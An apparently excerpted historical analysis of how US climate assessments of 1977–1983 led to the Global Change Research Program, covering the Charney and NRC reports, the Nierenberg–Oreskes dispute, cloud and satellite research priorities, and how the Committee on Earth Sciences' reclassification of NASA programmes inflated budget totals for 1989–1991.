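| Warming | 1.5 to 4.5°C for a doubling, more probably in the lower part | 2°C by about 2040, more than 5°C by 2100 |
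| Rise in sea level | about 70 cm over the next 100 years | 48 to 380 cm by 2100 |
| Immediate change in energy policy | none recommended | no feasible option would make much difference |

The committee's figure for sea level falls inside the EPA's very wide range. Smagorinsky nevertheless told an audience in Youngstown, Ohio, that the agency had been "hell-bent on coming up with spectacular numbers". The Reagan administration cited *Changing Climate* as proof that the EPA had exaggerated. Nierenberg and colleagues find that the committee's projections were much closer than the EPA's to those of the IPCC in 2007. This counts in the committee's favour, but other forecasts could also have been reasonable in 1983.

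### What to do about it

*Changing Climate* came out of Congress's effort to subsidise synthetic fuel. The Energy Security Act, which President Carter signed in June 1980, set up a corporation to encourage production of two million barrels a day by 1992. To satisfy Senator Ribicoff and others who worried about carbon dioxide, Congress also used the Act to order the Academy to study the gas and its "economic, physical, climatic and social effects" within three years.

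The study then ran short of money. The OSTP provided $250,000 at first but did not approve the rest until 26 June 1981, after William Nierenberg and the committee's executive secretary, John Perry, had lobbied the office and Congress for months. Apart from Smagorinsky's review, most work stopped for almost a year. By the time the committee reported, the synthetic fuel programme was dead, so the decision that the study was meant to inform no longer had to be made.

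None of the NRC reports called for an early move away from fossil fuels. The 1977 panel came closest. It wanted conservation measures studied further and adopted promptly, and it thought climate might be the limiting factor on burning fossil fuels over the next few centuries. In 1983 the committee recommended research and development that could create alternatives, and suggested that other greenhouse gases might be easier to control first.

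The EPA was more alarmed but had no better remedy to propose. It found that only a complete ban on coal and shale oil from 2000 would be effective, and even that would just reduce the projected warming from 5 to 3.5°C. Seidel and Keyes judged such a ban economically and politically impossible. They recommended faster research on adapting to a warmer climate and on narrowing the range for climate sensitivity. The two rival reports of October 1983 therefore gave the government similar advice, although they disagreed about how bad the warming would be.

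### The historians' dispute

Oreskes, Conway and Shindell (2008), in *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss*, give a very different account. They argue that by 1980 scientists were moving towards agreement on limiting carbon dioxide, and that the chairman, William Nierenberg, altered the 1983 summary to play down the physical scientists' concerns and give more prominence to the economists' views. Nicolas Nierenberg and his two co-authors wrote their 2010 article as a rebuttal. He and one co-author, Victoria Tschinkel, are the chairman's children, so they were defending their family's reputation. But the article relies heavily on minutes, letters and peer reviews that other historians can check in the archives of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, which their father directed.

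The reports support the rebuttal on whether an agreement to act was emerging. Charney's panel proposed no policy. Nierenberg and colleagues quote JASON's finding that the uncertainties were so great that "now is not the proper moment" for far-reaching action. An international meeting at Villach had also called a plan to control carbon dioxide premature. Some prominent scientists did want the government to hold back. MacDonald wrote to the Academy's president in August 1979 that he hoped the country would understand the long-term consequences before spending heavily on synthetic fuel, and Woodwell told the Department of Energy that he saw little basis for making the problem worse. But these were individual views, and MacDonald's letter went further than the report he had chaired. The rebuttal concedes that whether a consensus was emerging in 1983 is "open to debate".

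The 2008 article also cited the chairman's conservative politics and his work on Reagan's transition team to explain why the Academy chose him. The transition team can't have been a reason, because Verner Suomi asked him to lead the first panel in October 1979 and the Climate Research Board formally appointed him in September 1980, two months before Reagan's election. The article quoted him as writing that carbon dioxide was "not particularly different" from other disturbances, but the fuller passage is about the difficulty of forecasting. Congress had asked about economic effects, so he didn't need a private reason to include two economists. These replies are convincing about how he got the job and what he wrote in 1978, but they don't address what he did to the summary five years later.

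Jesse Ausubel, who worked with the committee, wrote the ninety-page synthesis, and the chairman did some editing. Oreskes and her co-authors say that it took the most reassuring view wherever the science was uncertain. Nierenberg and colleagues trace the disputed passages to the chapters. The lower estimate of climate sensitivity came from Weller's group, and the slower emissions growth came from Nordhaus and Yohe. The synthesis went beyond Revelle's chapter on sea level by warning that a rise of even 70 centimetres could worsen coastal erosion and storm surges. Nierenberg and colleagues also count the first thirteen of the executive summary's twenty-one paragraphs as purely scientific. The tracing is much better evidence than the count, because a summary can be mostly about physics and still have an economist's tone.

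The two sides also read the peer reviews differently. Alvin Weinberg, a leading advocate of nuclear power, complained that the whole draft gave an impression of "let's cool it". The 2008 article emphasized his review. According to the rebuttal, he was one of more than twenty reviewers, most of whom approved, and the only other strong critic wanted the committee to do more to calm extreme fears. Weinberg also wanted a prominent paragraph on nuclear power, which gave him a reason to want more urgency, though he could still have been right about the tone.

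Some of this may never be settled, because Nierenberg and colleagues could not find the exact draft that the reviewers saw or the committee's formal response to them. Perry, their main witness on whether members agreed, wrote in 2007 that he would never have let the report go forward over an explicit objection. He was recalling events from 24 years earlier for which he had been partly responsible, but a note he wrote in November 1983 supports him. In it he joked that everyone liked the report and there was no interesting hate mail.

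The lack of formal dissent shows that every member could accept the text, but not that they all thought the problem equally serious. Woodwell, for example, had taken a much harder line on synthetic fuel in 1979 than the committee did in 1983.

### Why they could still agree to ask for research

The committee maintained its agreement partly by avoiding policy. Lester Machta, a NOAA scientist, feared that Schelling's chapter would raise more questions with Congress than it settled. According to minutes from March 1982 cited by Nierenberg and colleagues, he was "reassured" to hear that the chapter would make no recommendations. The group agreed at the same meeting that "talk about mitigation is premature". Members did not vouch for one another's chapters even on the science. According to the preface, they felt unable to judge the details as a group and endorsed only the more general findings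 in the synthesis.

In 1983, disagreements about facts gave members on both sides an obvious reason to ask for research. Woodwell believed that clearing forests released between 1.8 and 4.7 billion tonnes of carbon a year. Machta and the geochemist Peter Brewer thought that was too high, and that plants and soils might even be absorbing carbon on balance. The committee compromised on about 2 billion tonnes, the most that models of the air and ocean could accommodate. Later estimates showed that the land had been absorbing carbon in the 1980s, so Woodwell was wrong.

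People also wanted research for opposite reasons, so those who feared a catastrophe and those who expected a manageable nuisance could make the same request. The National Academies argued in 1977 that time was short, because developing new energy sources and making reliable climate forecasts would each take decades. It warned that if governments waited until they felt the change, "the die will already have been cast". Schelling's group asked for patience in 1980 because it thought there was time to learn.

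Agreement that research was needed did not produce agreement on which research to do.

| Report | Research it asked for |
|---|---|
| *Energy and Climate* (1977) | A worldwide programme on climate, energy demand, food and the carbon cycle, including satellite surveys of cleared land, carbon isotopes in tree rings and repeat measurements of bomb-test tritium in the ocean |
| JASON (1979) | Data on how fast ocean life turns over, how much organic debris shallow seas bury and how much soil carbon can reach the air |
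| Second assessment (1982) | Satellite data on clouds and radiation, ocean experiments, records of past climates, standard tests for models and monitoring for early signs of warming |
| *Changing Climate* (1983) | A larger research effort in several fields, including alternative fuels |

The 1977 panel saw that the work would need coordinating, found no existing body able to do it, and proposed a national Climatic Council to link scientists with the federal agencies. Four years later David Slade, who chaired the government's interagency committee on carbon dioxide, told William Nierenberg that current and proposed work still focused too much on the carbon cycle and too little on everything else.

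## Turning an assessment into a list of research to fund

An official could accept Charney's estimate of about 3°C and still not know what research to fund. A budget request has to state what is unknown, how to find it out, why this should come before other work, and roughly when results will come. NASA and the NRC supplied most of this in plans published between 1982 and 1988. Premise 3, that someone can turn the agreement into questions that funded research could answer, therefore holds for climate. But many of the planners wanted satellites or a general study of the planet, and carbon dioxide was only one of their reasons.

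In the mid-1970s the Department of Energy organised a large research programme on the consequences of using fossil fuels. Workshops under Roger Revelle outlined an agenda that covered the carbon cycle, ecosystems and the part played by people. According to the 1999 history from the National Academies, this agenda was very close to the later USGCRP's. In practice the work stayed narrower. *The Carbon Dioxide Problem* (Abarbanel, Chamberlain and colleagues, 1980), JASON's review of the department's programme, devoted a chapter to research priorities on the carbon cycle, and David Slade was still complaining about the imbalance a year later. If Revelle's workshops had much the same questions as the USGCRP a decade earlier, a good list was not enough to produce a coordinated budget.

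### Clouds, from a caveat to a top priority

Charney's panel had raised the top of its estimated warming range by 1°C because the effect of high clouds was so uncertain. In 1982 the CO2/Climate Review Panel asked for satellite data on clouds and radiation. By early 1990 the Committee on Earth Sciences had ranked the role of clouds first among five priorities in "climate and hydrologic systems", the largest of the seven scientific elements in its programme. The committee favoured questions that would soon improve models of the Earth, and hardly anyone disputed that general circulation models simulated clouds badly.

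The committee warned that a change of a few per cent in the amount or type of cloud could greatly strengthen or counteract the effect of greenhouse gases. By Charney's figures, 3% more cloud at every level would remove 1.2 of the 4 watts that come from doubling carbon dioxide. If the extra cloud reflected as much sunlight but trapped no heat, it would remove 2.7 watts, about two-thirds of the total. Low clouds come closer to this case than high ones, so researchers had to know the type of cloud as well as the amount.

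The committee divided the problem into where clouds are, how they reflect and absorb radiation, and how clouds and radiation affect each other as the climate changes. It then listed projects that could help.

| Project | Agencies | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth Radiation Budget Experiment | NASA, using NOAA satellites as well as its own | Measure the energy that the Earth gains from the sun and loses to space | Observing from 1985 |
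| International Satellite Cloud Climatology Project, with field campaigns | NASA, NOAA and NSF | Build a global data set on clouds and radiation | Begun in 1983 |
| Earth Observing System | NASA | Make long-term measurements of the whole planet, including clouds | Proposed |
| Atmospheric Radiation Measurements | Department of Energy | Improve how models treat clouds and radiation | Proposed |

In the first project, a question about physics became a question about equipment. A weather satellite in polar orbit passes over a given place at roughly the same hours each day, and can miss clouds that form and clear in between. The Earth System Sciences Committee, which advised NASA, explained in 1986 that the project therefore combined two polar-orbiting NOAA satellites with a NASA satellite that stayed closer to the equator. Together they could sample the day evenly.

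Such measurements improve forecasts by improving the models. A model's grid is too coarse to contain individual clouds, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas. The Committee on Earth Sciences planned to improve these formulas using results from the satellite cloud project and the Department of Energy's measurements.

Two of the four projects were older than the global change programme, and scientists had been trying to measure the Earth's radiation from orbit since the start of the space age. The planners linked work that agencies were already doing to a ranked question, then asked for a larger effort to follow it.

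The committee was less definite about when it would have an answer. It expected forecasts of the next 30 to 60 days to be possible within three to five years, and regular forecasts of year-to-year variations within about ten. It also expected some predictions for ten to twenty years ahead to emerge during the 1990s. The first two kinds of forecast depended on advances in weather forecasting and in understanding El Niño, which had little to do with carbon dioxide. The committee set no date in its entry on clouds, and the IPCC was still giving Charney's range in 2013.

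### Goody's workshop and the Earth as one system

Participants in Richard Goody's 1982 NASA workshop considered whether the agency could document, understand and possibly predict changes affecting the Earth's habitability over 5 to 50 years. In *Global changes*, Goody (1982) identified human activity as the main cause of such changes and argued that over decades the atmosphere, oceans, land, ice and living things form "a single interlocking system". Some parts of this system would be much easier to study than others, with the atmosphere the easiest and the biosphere the hardest.

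Charney's panel had set aside the timing of the warming and the response of forests and soils, and Goody's workshop made both subjects for research. Its main contribution was the scope of the later programme, since studying the whole system over decades would need many disciplines and global observations.

NASA presented the idea, under the name Global Habitability, at a United Nations space conference the same year. American officials expected other countries to welcome a peaceful environmental project they were invited to join, but the response was openly hostile. *"We were shot down!"* (Barton, 2021) concludes that this hostility caused the initiative to fail and that hardly anyone remembers the initiative today. The National Academies nevertheless treat the workshop as the USGCRP's immediate precursor. Both accounts can be right, because the idea of a single system survived the initiative.

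### The Earth Observing System

NASA's Advisory Council set up the Earth System Sciences Committee in 1983, under Francis Bretherton of the National Center for Atmospheric Research. Its members called their approach "Earth system science". They studied the planet as a set of interacting processes and divided the work by timescale instead of by discipline. Their stated goal was to understand the Earth on all timescales, up to billions of years. They also set a more urgent "challenge" of learning to predict the natural and human-caused changes of the next decade to century.

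The committee admitted that nobody could yet rank research across all the Earth sciences. It started with the subjects to which satellites could contribute most, then worked out which measurements on the ground and at sea were needed to support them. This was reasonable for advisers to a space agency, but it meant that they chose the tool before ranking the research questions.

Within those limits, the committee distinguished measurements by how ready they were. Scientists were already recording cloud extent and carbon dioxide, for example, and needed to continue. They had techniques for measuring wind stress and chlorophyll across the oceans but were not using them with enough accuracy or coverage. They still had to develop a method for measuring rainfall and tropical winds globally. An agency could use these distinctions to see which projects needed operating money, which needed a new satellite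 and which were still laboratory work.

The largest item was the Earth Observing System, which an earlier NASA working group had proposed as an information system for remote sensing. In the 1986 plan, large platforms in polar orbit would carry instruments to image the surface, probe it with radar, and measure the atmosphere's composition and energy balance. A data network would let scientists combine the results. According to the National Academies' *Accomplishments of the U.S. Global Change Research Program* (2017), the weather satellites of the time generally lacked the long-term accuracy and precision that such work needed.

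The plan also specified how long the observations would have to last, quoting a 1985 National Academy of Sciences briefing to the White House that recommended 20 years of continuous records. That would cover two sunspot cycles, five to ten volcanic eruptions and two to five El Niños. The Academy also expected greenhouse warming to exceed natural variation over such a period. Bretherton's committee wanted Congress to fund the system from 1989, with a first launch in 1994, so the first 20-year record would have been complete in 2014. Congress approved the start in October 1990.

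Hansen (2024) strongly criticises the design. NASA managers at first proposed huge platforms that astronauts would bolt together after the Space Shuttle had carried up the parts in several launches. He accepts that the agency's administrator may have imposed limits on the managers, but thinks they had a duty to question instructions that could delay the observations. The 1986 plan partly supports him. The committee wrote that the opportunities the planned Space Station offered were important to its conclusions, and it counted repairs by Shuttle crews as an advantage. There was a scientific case for flying instruments together, since readings from the same viewpoint are easier to compare, but the question about clouds could be studied without astronauts.

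### From carbon dioxide to "global change"

The National Research Council (NRC) was meanwhile planning the American part in the International Geosphere-Biosphere Programme, a worldwide study of how physical, chemical and biological processes regulate the Earth's environment. The NRC's *Toward an international geosphere-biosphere program* (1983), the report of a workshop at Woods Hole, already had "a study of global change" in its subtitle. A committee under John Eddy then wrote the NRC's *Global change in the geosphere-biosphere* (1986), which set initial priorities for the programme. The committee wanted to understand how human actions were altering the environment against a background of natural change, and its report declared the science ready for the task. The International Council of Scientific Unions endorsed the programme in September 1986.

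The National Research Council's *Toward an Understanding of Global Change* (1988) narrowed the task to what the United States should contribute. It gave federal agencies an outside scientific framework for climate and other environmental changes. Bretherton's committee had similarly used the 1986 plan as one of its guides to scientific priorities.

The carbon dioxide problem gave scientists one reason to widen the subject, because nobody could predict the concentration of the gas without knowing how much the oceans and forests would absorb. Woodwell and Machta had disagreed even about whether the land was gaining or losing carbon. The ozone hole gave scientists another reason. According to the National Academies, earlier studies had looked for slow, incremental ozone losses, and the severity of the actual losses came as a complete surprise. A programme designed to detect only expected changes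 might miss the next surprise too.

A wider subject also let more agencies take part. Bretherton's committee gave the main roles to NASA, NOAA and NSF, but it also named the Departments of the Interior, Agriculture, Energy and Defense as principal participants in this kind of research. Agriculture had a reason to take part in research on crops and soils, and Interior in research on water and geology. The National Research Council's Committee on Global Change had six sponsors, including the Departments of Energy and Defense.

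The wider subject was probably also less controversial at home. *The Discovery of Global Warming*, an online history, describes how climate science and its funding came under attack in the 1980s, when environmentalists who wanted regulation were fighting conservatives who opposed it. Planners could request money for a programme on natural and human-caused change without first settling how much of the warming was human-caused. Bretherton's committee said societies "may wish to consider" changing their use of fossil fuels, moving grain production and redistributing water in droughts. The planners justified the wider scope on scientific grounds, so any political motive is an inference.

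The drawback was a looser connection to the original warning. One of the satellite missions in the 1986 plan would have mapped the Earth's gravity and magnetic field, mainly to study the planet's interior. This had some use for climate research, because oceanographers need an accurate gravity map to work out currents from the height of the sea. Other items, such as the motion of the continents, had almost no bearing on climate. The fiscal 1991 request included $80.9 million for solid-Earth research, compared with $15 million for human interactions with the environment.

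But the programme was still connected to Charney's subject, though it was no longer only about it. About 88% of the same request was for climate, the chemical cycles that include carbon, and ecosystems. The National Institute for Global Environmental Change's *The US government and global environmental change research* also identifies global warming as the chief problem that made such ambitious research seem imperative.

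### A law and an office without a common budget

By 1980 the National Climate Program had an expert estimate, a law, an office and a reviewed plan, which was most of what the later programme had several years afterwards. The 1978 Act and an interagency office were already in place when scientists reviewed the program's first plan at Woods Hole from 16 to 21 July 1979, the week before Charney's panel met there to make its estimate. The reviewers' report became the National Research Council's *Strategy for the National Climate Program* (1980).

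The National Research Council (NRC) returned to the programme at a meeting in July 1985. According to the Illinois State Water Survey, 90 leaders in the atmospheric sciences attended, along with people from state and federal agencies. The NRC published the results in 1986 as *The National Climate Program: Early Achievements and Future Directions*. The review found several problems, and in its 2010 history the NRC singled out the Act's failure to stop agencies from budgeting separately.

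If NOAA had saved money by dropping its share of the satellite experiment that measured the Earth's radiation, for example, NASA's satellite would still have worked, but the experiment would have lost its coverage of the poles. An OMB examiner looking only at NOAA's request might have seen a small, sensible cut. Agencies with separate budgets could still work together, as NASA and NOAA did on this experiment, but they needed a new arrangement each time, and the programme office could not require one.

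Bretherton's committee saw the same weakness in 1986. It suggested that senior officials from the agencies form a group to review programmes in depth and agree on priorities, as another group already did for oceanography. The 1990 Act went further than the 1978 Act by requiring an interagency committee to give every participating agency guidance each year on preparing its budget request for global change research.

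## How the budgets for 1989 to 1991 were put together

OMB was better placed than the National Climate Program office to make agencies budget together, because it received every agency's request. In 1987 NASA, NOAA and NSF wrote a joint letter to OMB proposing to present their global change budgets together. Within three years the President was asking Congress for more than a billion dollars under one heading.

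Premise 4, that a budget institution turns research questions into appropriations, therefore holds for global change. But slightly over half of the growth in the programme's published totals came from a change in what the Committee on Earth Sciences (CES) counted.

### A committee with nothing to offer

William Graham signed the charter of the Committee on Earth Sciences (CES) on 6 March 1987. He set the committee up under the Federal Coordinating Council for Science, Engineering, and Technology, which he chaired and through which the White House coordinated research agencies. According to the charter, which the committee reprinted in its first budget document, the CES was to review federal earth science, identify research needs, write long-range plans and advise on policy. The committee had no money and no power over any agency's budget. Its members were officials paid by their own agencies,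 which also lent the staff. Only one of the seven tasks listed in the charter concerned the greenhouse effect, and that was to answer a request from Congress about holding an "International Year of the Greenhouse Effect" in 1991.

The committee's first chairman was Tony Calio, the head of NOAA. The case study *This far and no further* calls his first meeting a disaster. The other agencies would not follow him, and OMB warned them that there would be no extra money for the subject. After Calio left government, Graham had to decide whether to revive the committee or drop it.

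The meeting's failure is understandable. Calio ran one of the three agencies competing to lead the field, so NASA and NSF had reason to distrust him. OMB was also asking the agencies to give up some independence while ruling out the obvious reward for doing so.

Graham started again with Dallas Peck, director of the US Geological Survey. The Survey had only $5.3 million of global change research in fiscal 1989, the least of the seven agencies involved, which probably made Peck less threatening as a chairman. In *Edited Oral History Transcript*, Butler (2010), NASA's planner for the Earth Observing System, credits Peck, Robert Corell of NSF and Shelby Tilford of NASA with making the arrangement work. Butler remembers some early tension with the Survey's staff, but thinks the leaders cared more about getting the programme done than about their own agencies' aims.

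Butler worked for NASA and was looking back more than twenty years, so his praise should be read with some caution. The leaders may have been as unselfish as he remembers, but by then they were not giving up much, because cooperation had begun to benefit their agencies. The budget of January 1989 requested an increase for global change research at all seven agencies, and the total rose by 42%.

The committee also avoided the quarrel that had ended Calio's chairmanship by deliberately not naming a lead agency. Instead, it wrote a statement of each agency's role. Peck remained chairman when George Bush succeeded Reagan in January 1989, and Corell became vice-chairman. D. Allan Bromley, Bush's science adviser, sent the second budget document to Congress with a letter praising Peck and Corell.

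It is less clear why OMB became willing to support new money. It had a seat from the start on the committee that planned the programme, so it could influence the budget requests before it received them. Under Bush its representative was Robert Grady, a political scientist and former speechwriter. According to Mervis, in *Bush Budget Appointee Wields Pen and Sword*, Grady's job covered most of the government's civilian research spending outside medicine. Few officials had more power to help or hurt the programme.

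### How the crosscut worked

The committee's main tool was the budget crosscut, a table that listed agencies down the side and scientific subjects across the top to show how the requests fitted together.

For fiscal 1991, for example, four agencies requested money to study past climates and environments, which the committee called "Earth system history". NSF requested $9.0 million, the Department of the Interior $8.0 million, the Department of Agriculture $1.1 million and NOAA $1.0 million. A budget examiner who saw only one agency's request would not have known that the government planned to spend $19.1 million on the subject. With the crosscut, the examiner could see the total and ask whether the agencies were duplicating one another's work.

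To decide what belonged in the table, the committee divided the research into two classes. **Focused** programmes were aimed specifically at global change. **Contributing** programmes helped, but agencies had begun them for other reasons. NOAA's weather satellites, for example, were contributing because NOAA flew them to forecast the weather. The headline totals included only focused programmes.

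The first crosscut began with a count of existing work. The committee published its figure of $133.9 million for fiscal 1989 when that year was already under way, so the figure covers what the agencies were doing before they had a common budget. The first joint request was $190.5 million for fiscal 1990.

By the following year the Committee on Earth Sciences had a regular procedure. It began evaluating agencies' proposals for fiscal 1991 in mid-July 1989. Agency representatives met over the next few months to agree on a recommended programme and its cost, and further reviews in the autumn led to the final budget. Starting in July let the committee influence the agencies' requests before they went to OMB, instead of adding them up afterwards.

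### Three levels of priority and seven tests

The committee set priorities at three levels. Its **strategic priorities**, which applied to the whole programme, were to support a broad national and international effort, identify both natural and human-caused changes, concentrate on interactions between parts of the Earth, and share the costs. The **integrating priorities** were work that every subject needed, such as long-term observations, data systems, studies of particular processes, and predictive models.

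The **science priorities** ranked seven subjects and the topics within each. Climate and hydrologic systems came first, followed by biogeochemical dynamics (the movement of carbon and other elements through air, water and living things) and ecological systems. Earth system history, human interactions, solid Earth processes and solar influences came lower. A satellite study of clouds would have ranked high at every level, because it would have provided observations, involved several disciplines and addressed the leading topic in the leading subject.

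Agencies' proposals also had to meet seven criteria:

- **Relevance.** The research had to serve the programme's goal and at least one of its scientific objectives.
- **Scientific merit.** It had to be sound, important and the product of a documented planning and review process.
- **Readiness.** Planning had to be mature and the work likely to produce needed advances. A later version of the criteria added the likelihood of early results.
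- **Linkages.** The committee looked for established connections with other agencies and countries.
- **Costs.** It considered whether the money was adequate, whether others could share the expense and what the project would cost in later years. It also looked at the balance between work in space and on the ground.
- **Existing research.** The most important programmes already running had to have enough support before new ones could begin.
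- **Agency approval.** The agency submitting the proposal had to approve it at policy level.

The criteria were suited to choosing between research projects. None of them concerned how much damage a given change might do, so the committee did not need to settle the arguments about how serious warming would be. The last criterion also left the agencies in control of what they offered, so the committee could reject a proposal but could not include one that the responsible agency refused to submit.

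It is harder to tell how much the ranking affected the money. The three leading subjects accounted for 88% of the focused programme in fiscal 1990, and the President wanted them to receive 87% of the increase for 1991. The new money therefore followed much the same pattern as the old, except for a noticeable shift towards ecosystems within the leading group. Solid Earth research ranked sixth of seven but had the fourth-largest budget, mainly because NASA had expensive programmes there. The committee had warned that not every subject would receive equal emphasis, and a satellite costs far more than a study of tree rings. Even so, the agencies' existing programmes seem to have shaped the overall division at least as much as the rankings did.

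### How $190.5 million became $659.3 million

The table gives the focused budget in millions of dollars, as the committee published it in January 1989, early 1990 and early 1991. Two of the columns cover fiscal 1990.

| Agency | 1989 | 1990, requested | 1990, restated | 1991, requested | 1991, enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 14.5 | 21.5 | 488.6 | 661.0 | 651.6 |
| NSF | 39.2 | 53.5 | 55.0 | 103.0 | 87.1 |
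| NOAA | 9.0 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 87.0 | 47.0 |
| Energy | 20.2 | 27.2 | 50.0 | 66.0 | 65.6 |
| Agriculture | 18.3 | 22.7 | 21.2 | 47.4 | 38.6 |
| Interior | 5.3 | 10.3 | 13.3 | 43.7 | 36.6 |
| EPA | 27.4 | 35.3 | 13.2 | 26.0 | 21.8 |
| Smithsonian | – | – | – | – | 5.4 |
| **Total** | **133.9** | **190.5** | **659.3** | **1,034.1** | **953.7** |

The total for fiscal 1990 rose by $468.8 million between the first and second documents. NASA accounted for $467.1 million of the increase, and the combined total for the other six agencies rose from $169.0 million to $170.7 million.

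The committee explained the jump in a footnote to its second document. Congress had passed its appropriations for the year, and the committee had reconsidered which programmes were focused and which were contributing. It wrote that most of the increase came from reclassifying several NASA programmes from contributing to focused.

In January 1989 the committee listed TOPEX/Poseidon, a satellite mission to measure the height of the sea surface, among the programmes it had left out because they served other primary purposes. A year later it described the mission as part of NASA's focused work. The mission's purpose had not changed, but its budget now counted towards the programme's total.

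Nobody can calculate the exact value of the transfer from these documents, because the committee gave no figure for it and its first document had no table of contributing programmes to compare with the second. "The bulk" of $468.8 million should mean at least $234 million. The true amount was probably close to the whole of NASA's increase, since otherwise Congress would have given NASA many times what the President had requested. The Scientist's *Billion-Dollar Budget For Global Change Means Big Boosts For NASA, NOAA, NSF* reports that Corell also said the 1990 budget had grown because agencies redefined existing activities.

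The other agencies' figures also do not show the effect of Congress's decisions clearly. The Department of Energy's figure rose by $22.8 million and the EPA's fell by $22.1 million, nearly cancelling out. The committee did not explain how much of either change came from decisions by Congress and how much from a new definition, so it is impossible to tell how much of the $56.6 million increase requested for 1990 the agencies received.

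The restatement has a large effect on any account of the programme's growth. The request for 1991 was $900.2 million higher than the figure for 1989, which looks like nearly an eightfold increase in two years. That difference has three parts:

| Source of the difference | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Increase requested for 1990 | 56.6 | 6% |
| Restatement of 1990 | 468.8 | 52% |
| Increase requested for 1991 | 374.8 | 42% |

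The programme's 1991 request passed a billion dollars only because the committee had changed what it counted. Without the $467.1 million added to NASA's line, the request would have been about $567 million.

The restatement also raised NASA's share of the total budget from 11% in January 1989 to 74%. Before it, NSF had the largest budget, and the programme looked like one of university research, ecology and policy studies. On paper, the programme was now mostly NASA's work.

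There was a reasonable case for including the satellites. The programme's first objective was to monitor the Earth, and it would have been odd to plan that without NASA's main Earth-observing missions. The committee had also said in January 1989 that it expected to move some contributing programmes into the focused class, although it expected this to take several years. Once the missions were in the crosscut, the committee could compare them with everything else on its list. The transfer may have improved planning, but it did not fund any additional research.

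In its 1990 figures, the committee classed 95% of NASA's relevant spending as focused, but less than 6% of NOAA's. The difference makes some sense, because NOAA had to put forecasting first. Butler gives the example of a satellite losing power, whose operators would have to keep the weather instruments running and switch off the climate research. NASA's research missions did not have that conflict. But if the committee had counted NOAA's contributing programmes as focused, the total for 1990 would have been $300.6 million higher without any change in the work.

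In 2010 the National Research Council put federal support for the programme in 1990 at $2.2 billion in 2008 dollars. The restated $659.3 million comes to only about $1 billion in 2008 dollars. The council's figure is much closer to the combined total for focused and contributing programmes, which was $1,513.1 million at the time. Sources can therefore give three very different sizes for the programme in the same year, depending on who did the counting and when.

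### The new money for 1991

For fiscal 1991 the President requested $374.8 million, or 57%, more than the restated figure for 1990. Corell told The Scientist that this increase was new money, unlike the previous year's. As the committee's vice-chairman he had an interest in saying so, but its tables mostly support his claim.

The contributing class grew from $853.8 million to $918.2 million, whereas it should have shrunk if the agencies had again moved old programmes into the focused class. The EPA's contributing budget fell by $32.7 million while its focused budget rose by $12.8 million, so some or all of that rise could have been relabelled existing work. The other six agencies' contributing budgets all rose at least slightly.

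"New" here means new to the global change programme. An agency could have found some of the money by asking for less elsewhere in its budget, and the crosscut would not have shown that reduction.

In early 1991 the Committee on Earth Sciences, which had by then added "Environmental" to its name, reported that Congress had enacted $953.7 million for fiscal 1991, about 8% less than the request. The next table compares the increase the President requested for each agency with the increase Congress approved, both measured from the restated 1990 figures.

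| Agency | Requested increase ($ million) | Requested growth | Enacted increase ($ million) | Share of requested increase enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 172.4 | 35% | 163.0 | 95% |
| NOAA | 69.0 | 383% | 29.0 | 42% |
| NSF | 48.0 | 87% | 32.1 | 67% |
| Interior | 30.4 | 229% | 23.3 | 77% |
| Agriculture | 26.2 | 124% | 17.4 | 66% |
| Energy | 16.0 | 32% | 15.6 | 98% |
| EPA | 12.8 | 97% | 8.6 | 67% |
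| **Seven agencies** | **374.8** | **57%** | **289.0** | **77%** |

These figures are the best evidence for premise 4. Seven agencies asked for a coordinated set of increases, and Congress approved about three-quarters of the money. NASA received the largest amount, but the other six agencies' focused budgets grew by a much larger percentage, from $170.7 million to $296.7 million.

The figures also show the limits of the crosscut. The committee had asked Congress to treat the programme as a single effort, but the Department of Energy received almost all of its requested increase and NOAA less than half. Many projects depended on several agencies, so a shortfall at one could hold up the others. For example, NASA, NOAA and NSF were jointly responsible for a major study of ocean circulation.

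NOAA's shortfall may also be partly a matter of definition. The early 1990 document put its contributing programmes for fiscal 1991 at $315.9 million, but a year later the committee gave $467.7 million for the same programmes and year. The increase suggests that the committee had changed its rules again, and some of the work in NOAA's original request may have been moved to the contributing class. The Smithsonian's $5.4 million, which was not in the request at all, is a smaller sign of the same problem.

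The largest new project was NASA's Earth Observing System. By the committee's figures, it received $191.0 million in fiscal 1991, more than NASA's entire increase, so part of the money must have replaced spending on earlier studies or other missions. Butler had started planning the system in late 1981 or early 1982. He recalls that the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 set it back three years, and that it survived because the need to understand the global environment remained. The plan was well developed by the time Congress approved the start, about nine years after planning began.

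The committee had prepared both budgets before the Global Change Research Act became law, so the Act made an existing arrangement permanent. The National Research Council credits the Act with giving the committee more direct responsibility for the budget in the late 1980s and early 1990s, which cannot be right for the earlier years. After the Act passed, the directors of OMB and OSTP jointly issued terms of reference several months before each year's budget process began, setting out what the two offices, the agencies and the committee each had to do. The council concludes from this history mainly that such a programme needs the attention of senior officials at both offices, and the committee's failure under Calio supports that conclusion.

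### The small share for studying people

The committee's accounting decisions had their most striking effect on "human interactions", the part of the programme about people. In January 1989 it mainly covered the effects of global change on human activities, such as a longer or shorter growing season for farmers. A year later the committee put more emphasis on how people cause environmental change through population growth, energy use, farming and regulation.

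| Budget figure | Human interactions ($ million) | Whole focused programme ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 22.0 | 133.9 | 16.4% |
| 1990, requested | 22.0 | 190.5 | 11.5% |
| 1990, restated | 4.8 | 659.3 | 0.7% |
| 1991, requested | 15.0 | 1,034.1 | 1.5% |
| 1991, enacted | 28.3 | 953.7 | 3.0% |

The addition of NASA's satellites explains only part of the fall in the human interactions share in 1990. If the committee had still counted $22.0 million for human interactions, the share would have been 3.3%. But the amount also fell by more than three-quarters, mainly because the category no longer included the EPA's $16.4 million. In January 1989 the Committee on Earth Sciences had written that about two-thirds of the human interactions budget was for policy studies and "not earth science research". The committee probably decided to stop counting these studies, although it did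 not explain the change. The EPA's work was not listed under human interactions in the contributing class either.

That class contained another $71.4 million for human interactions in 1990, nearly all of it from the Department of the Interior. With both classes included, the share was about 5%. The focused programme therefore understates how much the government was spending on the subject, but it does show how little of that spending agencies had designed with global change in mind.

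The President's request for 1991 would have tripled the focused amount to $15.0 million. NSF planned to study the economic causes of deforestation and whether laws on water use worked, and to set up sites for long-term research on how societies and their environments change together. The Department of Energy would continue to collect data on fossil fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions. The Committee on Earth Sciences wrote that without an understanding of human behaviour, its models would be inadequate for explaining global change or developing policies to deal with it.

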